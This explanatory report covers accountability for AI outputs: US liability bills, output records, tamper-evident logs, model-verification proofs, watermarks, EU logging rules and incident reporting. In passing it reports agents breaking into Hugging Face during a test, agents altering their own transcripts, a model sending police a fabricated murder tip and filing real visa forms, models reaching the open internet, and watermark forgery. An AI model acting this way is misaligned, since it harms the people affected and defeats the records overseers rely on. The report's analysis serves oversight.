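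The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. A developer would be liable for a dangerous defect even if it had taken all possible care. The bill would also address two of Nissenbaum's barriers. Developers could not use contracts to waive or unreasonably limit this liability, and if a developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place. A customer who was given a false refund rule by an airline's chatbot could then sue the airline even if the chatbot's developer was abroad.

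The bill fits the Hugging Face incident less well. Its defect rules apply to a product at the time the developer sells or distributes it, but the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Critics have other objections. Bexis (2025), on a product-liability law blog, argues that the bill significantly changes familiar legal doctrines and starts from findings about chatbot harms for which no court had yet held anyone liable. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts damage to American AI and the economy. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it.

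The AI Agent Accountability Act, a newer bill that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had proposed by 10 October 2026, comes closer to covering what happened in July. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards in order to measure those skills, so courts would have to decide what limits are reasonable in such a test.

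Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which was still a draft in October, would go further and hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This is strict liability, which the law already applies to activities such as blasting with explosives. A victim would not have to find out what went wrong inside a company whose records are mostly secret. Careful companies would have to pay too, and the usual objection is that this is unfair, but they should cause fewer accidents, and someone has to bear the loss when one happens. A stronger objection is that developers might hold back useful systems, because they would pay for the harm but collect only part of the benefit.

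The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) tries to limit that problem by reserving strict liability for disasters. The July 2026 template bill would apply to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models when a model caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Developers could not argue in their defense that the model had acted on its own. Those who published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even though they couldn't recall the copies. The bill would have no effect unless a state legislature adopted it.

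The Hugging Face break-in would probably fall below these thresholds, since even Delangue's $100 million demand was a tenth of the property-damage threshold. Responsibility for smaller losses could be even harder to assign. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which was pending in committee when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it, would let people send registered agents to shop and book for them. It doesn't settle whether the customer, seller, platform or agent's provider should pay when an agent goes beyond its instructions. In the law firm's example, a customer asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected.

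Strict liability would settle who pays, but it could also reduce what the public learns. A company that is liable whatever it did has less reason to explain its conduct in court, and the victim has less reason to ask about it. After the Hugging Face break-in, Delangue asked for the agents' records as well as compensation. A law that provided only compensation would not have met the request for records.

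## What record would let an output be traced and checked?

Tracing the Hugging Face break-in to a model required records from two companies. Checking an ordinary complaint about a chatbot requires a much smaller record, but someone must still have kept it. Cranefield and Oren point out that an agent that may have to account for its conduct must decide beforehand what information to preserve. An airline with a chatbot likewise has to choose what to save before it knows what anyone will complain about.

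### What the record must hold

Suppose that on 14 October 2026 a customer asks the airline's assistant about bereavement fares. It tells her that she can apply after travelling, but the airline's rule is that customers must apply before they fly. An invented record of this reply might look like this:

| Item | Question it answers | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Which rules and software were in force? | 14 October 2026, 15:42:07 UTC |
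| Principal | For whom did the assistant act? | The airline's customer service department |
| Model version | Which weights and serving software ran? | Release 4.1, weights fingerprint 9c2e…, software build 812 |
| System prompt | What were the standing instructions? | Version 23: "Answer from the retrieved policy. Be warm." |
| User input | What did the customer ask? | "Can I claim the bereavement fare after I fly?" |
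| Retrieved documents | What did the search supply? | Fare policy of 2023, which the airline replaced in March 2026 |
| Memory read | What came from earlier chats? | Nothing |
| Sampling settings | How large a part did chance play? | Temperature 0.3, random seed 55102 |
| Tool calls and results | What did other systems report? | Booking lookup: economy, two passengers |
| Output | What did the customer see? | "Yes, you can apply within 90 days of your ticket's date." |
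| Human approval | Who checked the reply, and what did they see? | Nobody; the airline required no approval |

An investigator can look for the source of the false sentence. The 90-day rule appears in the 2023 policy but not in the system prompt, the booking lookup or the customer's question. The model followed the instruction in its system prompt to answer from the retrieved policy. The fault is therefore most likely in the search index, which still contained a policy the airline had replaced seven months earlier. Engineers can test this by running the question with and without the old document. They can also search the other records for the same document to find every customer who may have received the false rule, including those who never complained.

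A different entry in one row could change the conclusion. If the search had returned the current policy, the investigator would suspect the model's weights or the randomness of sampling. If the system prompt had included an instruction to reassure customers that they could always apply later, the fault would lie with whoever wrote that instruction.

The record has to give the exact model version, because one product name may cover several models in a year. An airline that rents its model usually sees only a version name, while the developer has the weights and knows which software ran them. The developer then holds part of the record, and that part may not match the airline's. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found no standard format for records of single outputs. Its list of what a record contains is similar to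 the one above but adds the system's uncertainty about its answer. This would be useful if it showed that the airline had ignored a warning, although *LAAF* notes that a confident error would raise no warning.

A review can be ceremonial, where a person merely signs off, or substantive, where the person examines the evidence. If a record contains only the word "approved", a reader can't tell which took place. The record should also include what the reviewer saw and how long the page was open.

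The software that runs the model should write this record, rather than the model itself, because the software can copy inputs and outputs as they pass through without relying on the model's account of them. The record also has to be stored where an agent can't access it, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had altered parts of some of the transcripts it examined.

### How a log can reveal tampering

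People may also want to alter the record. After a complaint, the airline could replace the 2023 policy in its log with the current one, which would make the developer's model look like the source of the error. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such a change, though it can't prevent it.

Such logs use a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is supposed to be practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before:

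h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)

Here r_i is the record and h_i its fingerprint in the chain. The procedure is as follows:

1. The log starts from an agreed value, h_0.
2. When the first reply goes out, the software computes h_1 from h_0 and the first record.
3. It computes h_2 from h_1 and the second record, and so on, so the latest fingerprint depends on every record before it.
4. At regular intervals, the airline sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company.
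5. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the chain from the stored records and compares the result with the outsider's copy.

If the airline changes the second of a thousand records, h_2 changes, and so does every later fingerprint. But the airline can recompute them all in well under a second, and the altered log will then look consistent. The chain protects against tampering by the airline only if somebody else has the old fingerprint. A regulator or an insurer could keep it, or a public website could host it, and its 32 bytes would reveal nothing about customers.

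With a chain, the customer would need every later record, including other people's conversations, to confirm that her own conversation is in the log. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software fingerprints each record, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until one top fingerprint remains. Each round halves the number of fingerprints, so a tree with 1,048,576 (2^20) records has 20 levels below the top. The customer needs only the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, which makes 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. She combines these with her own record's fingerprint and checks that the result matches the published top one.

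Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has used Merkle trees since 2013. A dishonest log operator could show one top fingerprint to some people and a different one to others, so the people who hold the fingerprints have to compare them. It is safer to have more than one holder.

The airline could also leave a conversation out of the log from the start, and the mathematical checks wouldn't detect the omission. To address this, the airline could give each customer a signed receipt with the record's fingerprint as soon as the reply appears. If the record is later missing from the log, the receipt shows that the airline had promised to include it. Moffatt had only a screenshot, which an airline could more easily have disputed.

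The log may also contain personal information that the airline later has to delete. The airline can therefore keep the conversations elsewhere and put only their fingerprints in the log. When it deletes a conversation, the fingerprint remains and the rest of the log can still be verified. Each record should then include a long random number, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess by computing its fingerprint.

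A tamper-evident log can contain false entries. If the software recorded release 4.1 while the developer was running a cheaper model, every fingerprint would still match. Finding such an error requires checking the output itself.

### Why a rerun may give a different reply

The obvious way to check an output is to run the recorded model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output. In practice, the two may differ even with the same random seed or with the temperature set to zero. The seed should fix the supposedly random choices in sampling. The temperature controls how random those choices are, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token, so it needs no seed.

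Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, describes 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model at temperature zero with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The model produced 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other eight said "New York City".

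The differences come from rounding. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

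Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The fix made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. The engineers had not put much effort into speed, so the slowdown should shrink. The results could still change on a different chip or after a software update, which is another reason to record the software build.

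The test with and without the old document only requires counting how often the false rule appears, so the original reply doesn't have to be reproduced exactly. Exact reproduction matters more when the airline and the developer disagree about which model was running.

### Checking which model produced an output

This disagreement could easily arise, for instance if the airline says that the developer changed the model without telling it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that tolerates rounding differences. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model on the recorded conversation to see which token it would have chosen next at each position, rather than having it generate a new reply. Every position starts from the recorded text, so an early difference can't spread.

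The method relies on how most serving software picks tokens. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds random noise that depends on the seed, then picks the token with the highest total. A checker with the same seed can reproduce the noise exactly. If the recorded token differs from the one the checker would have picked, the checker measures the gap between their totals. The gap is usually tiny when rounding caused the difference, but often large when the wrong model was used.

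With the right model and seed, more than 98% of tokens matched. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished the correct model from a copy with weights compressed to 4 bits, a common way to save money, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing). It was less reliable at detecting a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in a Qwen model when the unaltered runs came from two types of chip. A single token usually carries too little information to judge, so the method is better at catching a provider that routinely uses the wrong model than at proving that somebody changed one word.

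It can also catch honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went undetected for weeks and prevented the model from picking the most likely tokens. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. An investigator who examined only the weights and the prompt would have found nothing wrong.

Alternatively, the provider could save compressed fingerprints of the model's internal activity along with the reply. In the same paper, fingerprints from just two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. But a provider could write the reply by hand, run it through the model and save valid fingerprints. The fingerprints show that the text matches the activity, which doesn't help much in a dispute over whether the model wrote the text.

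All of these checks require a copy of the model, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have. A cryptographic proof can let the customer check a reply without one. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them, and later proves that a reply came from those weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that this could expose a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the reply. Until recently, such proofs took too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply with an earlier system would take about 18 days.

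Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, is far faster. The proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds to check, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg's own system proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops, but its proofs reveal information about the weights, so it suits openly released models.

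Both systems replace the usual decimal calculations with whole-number ones to avoid rounding problems, so they prove the output of a slightly different model. Solberg's whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same top token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers for the proof to cover the replies they received.

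*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks random samples of the calculations the provider actually ran, allowing for rounding. The method also keeps the system prompt secret while proving that it was the one the provider had committed to. But with the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The check would catch a provider that used a cheaper model for the entire reply, but it could miss a one-word change that makes the reply wrong, such as "before" to "after" in a refund rule. It also doesn't verify that what outside tools report is true.

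In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) also use spot checks. In a test on a 70-billion-parameter model, they divided the computation into 163 parts and proved the first, the last and three random ones. If one of the other 161 parts was false, it had a 3/161 chance of being selected, or about 1.9%, so it would take 37 independent checks to have an even chance of catching it. The provider must also seal its results before it learns which parts will be checked. If it can make the draw itself, it can seal a false result, look at the draw, and try again until the draw misses the false part. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Someone else therefore has to record the sealed results before the draw, for the same reason that someone else has to hold the top fingerprint of a log.

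| Method | Model in the test | Extra work for the provider | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues' replay check | Llama 3.1 8B and others | None; the checker does the work | No proof |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 72 to 94 times the usual GPU cost | 18.78 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times the computing time; 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |
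| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds of GPU time | 8 MiB |
| Lim and Yong's spot checks | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds for five parts | 4.34 MiB |

Other shortcuts need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), for example, uses techniques that already keep a user's data private to verify inference. Its method was about 15 times faster than the leading zero-knowledge method for one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model.

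A proof for a long reply costs a few cents, which could be affordable for a medical report or a disputed benefits decision, though probably not for every question about luggage. For most complaints, an auditor with access to the weights could use the replay check at far lower cost. In the sample case, either method would confirm that release 4.1 produced the reply, but the reply would still be false because the model repeated an old document.

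### Marks on the content itself

Provenance marks travel with the content, so they can help someone who comes across a suspicious image or paragraph and doesn't know where it came from. A record kept by the airline doesn't help that person. The best-known standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A program that generates an image attaches a fingerprint of the image and a statement about which tool made it and when, then signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then check who signed the statement and whether the image has changed since.

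The signature shows who made the statement, but not that the statement or the image is true. Taking a screenshot removes the metadata, as does uploading the file to some websites, so missing metadata is very weak evidence that a person made the image.

A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposes a simple version for text. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the preceding token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

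If half of the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. Finding at least 130 would be strong evidence of a watermark, because it would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 times. In a 20-token sentence, the same proportion is 13 green tokens, and at least that many would appear by chance about 13% of the time. A watermark can therefore help to identify a long report but is nearly useless for a single false sentence.

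Rewriting the text weakens the watermark, and people can forge one. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker could spend less than $50 to learn enough about some schemes to remove the watermark or add it to other text, succeeding more than 80% of the time on average. Forgery is the more serious problem for accountability because it could make a developer appear to be the source of text its model never produced. Google uses its own watermark, SynthID, on text from Gemini, but Chaturvedi and colleagues found no standardised scheme in production use.

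Even a perfect watermark would show only which company's system had probably generated the text. To learn who asked for it or what instructions the model had, an investigator would need that company's records.

### Finding the fault in an agent's log

An agent's log may contain thousands of entries like the one in the sample record, because each model call and tool call needs its own. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed such logs, along with agent identifiers and real-time monitoring, and discussed how hard it is to extend these measures to agents that people run on their own computers. When several agents work together, each entry should identify the one that triggered it, so that an investigator can trace a bad refund from the agent that paid it back to the one that misread the policy. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, already links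 operations this way, and its contributors have been extending it to language models and agents.

A complete log can still be difficult to interpret. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure, human experts marked the agent responsible and the step with the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then asked language models to identify both from the logs. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

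The definition is hard to apply partly because the investigator must imagine a different course of events. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) had the model do this explicitly, by correcting a suspected step and predicting what would have followed. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step to about 47% on one part of the same collection and 29% on the other. Newer models would probably do better. But a method that picks the wrong step even a quarter of the time could send engineers to fix the wrong component, and would be a poor basis for deciding who pays. Where possible, rerunning the task with the suspected step corrected would be much better evidence.

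The marked answers can't settle responsibility either, because they identify the agent that made the mistake but not the people who could have prevented it. In the sample case, the log shows that the search supplied the 2023 policy. It doesn't show whether the fares department told the search contractor about the new policy in March, whether the contract required the contractor to remove old documents, or who decided that bereavement questions needed no human approval. Any record of these facts would be in emails, contracts and meeting minutes.

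## What records does the law require, and who may see them?

The EU's AI Act, the broadest AI law so far, requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, marking exams, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. They also include AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The Act therefore doesn't require an airline to keep a record of what its chatbot tells customers about refunds.

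### Logs under the EU AI Act

The logging rule, reproduced in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, follow its performance after sale, and monitor it in use. The Act mostly leaves the contents to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd. Those logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, applies this list to every high-risk system, which the Act does not require.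 A company that sells hiring software must decide for itself whether to log the system prompt or the retrieved documents.

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless another law provides otherwise. Regulators can demand the logs but a rejected job applicant can't, although Article 86 entitles her to an explanation from the deployer of the AI's role in the decision. If she first suspects discrimination nine months later, the deployer may have lawfully deleted the only record that could be used to check its explanation.

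None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by a fixed deadline. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow task, such as sorting incoming documents by type. Companies have also lacked a common log format, because ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025.

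*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs would not be enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many failures come from confusion about who was supposed to check what, which a list of inputs and outputs doesn't show. The criticism is fair, since a record containing only the word "approved" also shows little about a review. But the extra records would mostly be about employees, who might not want them kept.

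### Product liability and missing evidence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives companies another reason to keep records, including for many systems that the AI Act's logging rule doesn't cover. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove a defect and show that it caused the damage. This is difficult when the evidence is on the manufacturer's servers, so the directive provides some help:

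1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

Suppose an AI system controls home heating. One winter, pipes burst in 100 homes, causing €8,000 of damage in each, and the owners blame the system for turning off the heat. In 70 of these homes, the owner had switched off the frost protection. A manufacturer with good logs can show this and pays only for the other 30 homes, a total of €240,000. If it withholds the logs and loses every case, it pays €800,000. Storing the logs would probably cost far less than the €560,000 difference.

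A manufacturer that is usually at fault has less reason to want logs. It might argue that it can't withhold what it never recorded, since the directive covers only evidence at the company's disposal. The directive partly addresses this by letting courts presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give the example of a product without legally required logging equipment. A high-risk system could fall under this rule once the AI Act's duties apply, but the heating system probably couldn't. If its owners showed that a defect was likely, they could still ask the court to presume one because the technical complexity made proof excessively difficult.

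Under the directive, people can generally bring claims for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, and for up to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A cautious company might therefore want to keep its logs for much longer than the six months the AI Act requires.

The directive would not help someone in Moffatt's position, who lost only money by paying too much for a flight. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It depends on national laws, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't rely on the directive directly against a company, though judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

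### Reporting an incident

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic was testing the model by having it make up and carry out tasks on random web pages. The instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It gave no name, and the police department's notification email went to spam.

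Anthropic found the fake murder tip in its own test logs on 28 September and published a report on 9 October, which also described other unintended actions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how a model that couldn't load a practice version of a visa form found the real one on a State Department website. The model submitted 20 incomplete applications there, but the department didn't process any of them. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026).

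The police called the delay unacceptable. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded with a statement on the day of the report. The Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, and called this "not optional". The statement mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the companies but no law, and it did not specify any consequences for companies that failed to disclose incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the statement in full.

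Reporting laws set more definite deadlines but often cover less. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares several of them. InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline and recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
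| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", narrowly defined | 15 days after discovery, to the state's emergency office; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours, to the state | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents" with the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office | In force |
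| White House statement | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | No stated penalty |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Serious incidents, including attempts to evade control or resist shutdown | Seven days, to the Commerce Department | Proposed in June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain incidents | To the Department of Homeland Security | Proposed in July |

Neither the false tip nor the Hugging Face break-in fits the state definitions well. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet that threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. European lawyers are less sure whether the EU rule covers the break-in. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think OpenAI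 may not have had to report it, because it caused no death, serious property damage or other listed harm. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

Even a broad definition would not have revealed the false tip much sooner. Anthropic reported it 83 days after it was made, but took 72 of those days to discover it. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a report to the state eleven days later would have been on time, though it would have missed a 72-hour deadline. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives companies a slight incentive not to look for problems. Anthropic had the record all along, and the police had little chance of tracing an anonymous tip to a model. A duty to search test logs regularly would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

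In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices that partly address this. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did and find the root cause. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Developers can also report near-misses, which are useful because they are likely to be much more common than disasters.

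The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (automatic measurements of how the system ran) (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and to companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that smaller open models need independent incident reporting too. They point to University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A duty to keep logs would be hard to impose on the person who released such a worm.

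Hoefer points out that all these duties share a difficulty, because a candid report says what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to learn. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post by the software company Emergent, reports that in November the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report incidents. If that is right, the White House changed its approach within about five weeks. However, a Justice Department memo of 3 December, described in Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026), tells companies to detect and fix problems quickly and be ready to explain their tools to prosecutors.

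American aviation law has a compromise that might work for AI. Nobody may use a National Transportation Safety Board accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but litigants can still present the facts the Board's investigators gather. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's analysis of its mistakes while keeping the original logs available to victims.

The public sees very little of what companies report to California. Under SB 53, the state's emergency office publishes a yearly summary of anonymous, aggregated information, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Someone harmed by an incident couldn't learn from this summary that it had affected them.

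### The ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times case

A copyright case has tested more directly who may see users' conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT logs, partly to look for answers that reproduced its articles. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. The Times and other news organisations feared this would destroy evidence, because people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

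On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered free and ordinary paid accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise business accounts. One user tried to intervene, arguing that the order created a nationwide mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected the argument because the order only required a private company to keep data it already had, for the limited purpose of a lawsuit.

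The duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving logs from some accounts that the news organisations had identified.

The parties then fought over access. The news organisations had first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, saying that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The judges thought that conversations without any newspaper text could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense, and that removing personal details and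 restricting who could read the logs gave users enough protection.

That protection is only partial, because people reveal a lot about themselves in what they write. In 2006, AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. New York Times reporters soon identified one of them, Thelma Arnold, from her searches. AOL had put its data on the open internet, whereas the court limited access to the ChatGPT sample. Still, the users in the sample had done nothing to become part of a lawsuit.

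### Privacy and the custody of records

The GDPR, the European data protection law, requires a company to collect only the personal data it needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can ask the company to delete their data, although it may keep what it needs for a legal claim. They can also request a copy, so a customer who received a false refund rule could ask the airline for her conversation without going to court. But she probably wouldn't get the system prompt or the retrieved documents that explain the error.

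A 2025 decision by the EU's Court of Justice went somewhat further. A woman in Austria had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. If the company that ran the assessment claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who would decide how much she could see.

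Records that help people question a company can also let others watch them. In October 2025, US prosecutors cited a man's use of ChatGPT when they accused him of starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Investigators may have good reasons to look at such records in some cases, but people ask chatbots about illnesses, affairs and trouble at work, and a company that keeps every conversation holds something close to a diary for each user. These collections are very large. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

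Deleting conversations quickly is the simplest way to protect privacy, but it would often destroy the evidence before anyone complained. Air Canada took about three months to admit that its chatbot's words to Moffatt were misleading. If the airline had held the only copy of the conversation and deleted it after 30 days, nobody could have checked what the chatbot said. A six-month limit would have worked, provided that the airline exempted the conversation from deletion once he complained. But any fixed limit fails people who don't realize in time that they have been harmed.

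Sealed storage allows a longer time limit with less risk. The company encrypts each conversation so that it can no longer open it alone. Suppose the decryption key is the number 41. A program picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 41, such as y = 41 + 7x, and gives one point on it to each of three parties. The airline gets (1, 48), a consumer group gets (2, 55), and a court office gets (3, 62). Any two of them can draw the line and recover 41, but a single point could lie on a line that crosses the axis at any number. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key. If the parties destroy their points when the time limit expires, nobody can read the conversation, even if an encrypted copy survives in a backup.

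Sealing the records leaves open when they may be unsealed. Requiring a court order each time would protect users well, but few people with a claim as small as Moffatt's would apply for one. Customers should be able to see their own records on request, and a judge's approval makes more sense when somebody wants to read other people's conversations. Even then, the New York Times case suggests that a judge may approve access to millions of conversations at once.

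An independent custodian could search the records and release only the answer. For instance, it could find and warn the customers who had received an outdated refund rule, without showing their conversations to the airline's opponents. The custodian would need money and technical skill, and would be an attractive target for hackers and governments. If the airline paid it directly and could replace it, customers would have reason to doubt its independence.

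Logs of internal tests need much less privacy protection than customers' conversations. The logs in which Anthropic found the false tip recorded a model visiting random web pages and presumably contained few customer secrets. A developer could keep such logs for years and let an outside investigator search them.

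## What makes an obligation on a company enforceable?

If an outside investigator found a serious fault in a developer's test logs, the developer could ignore the finding if it had no consequences. For an obligation to be enforceable, the investigator needs a stated duty to compare the company's records with, enough access to see what happened, and the authority to reach a finding. The company must then face a penalty that it can pay but would much rather avoid, and somebody must make it correct the fault.

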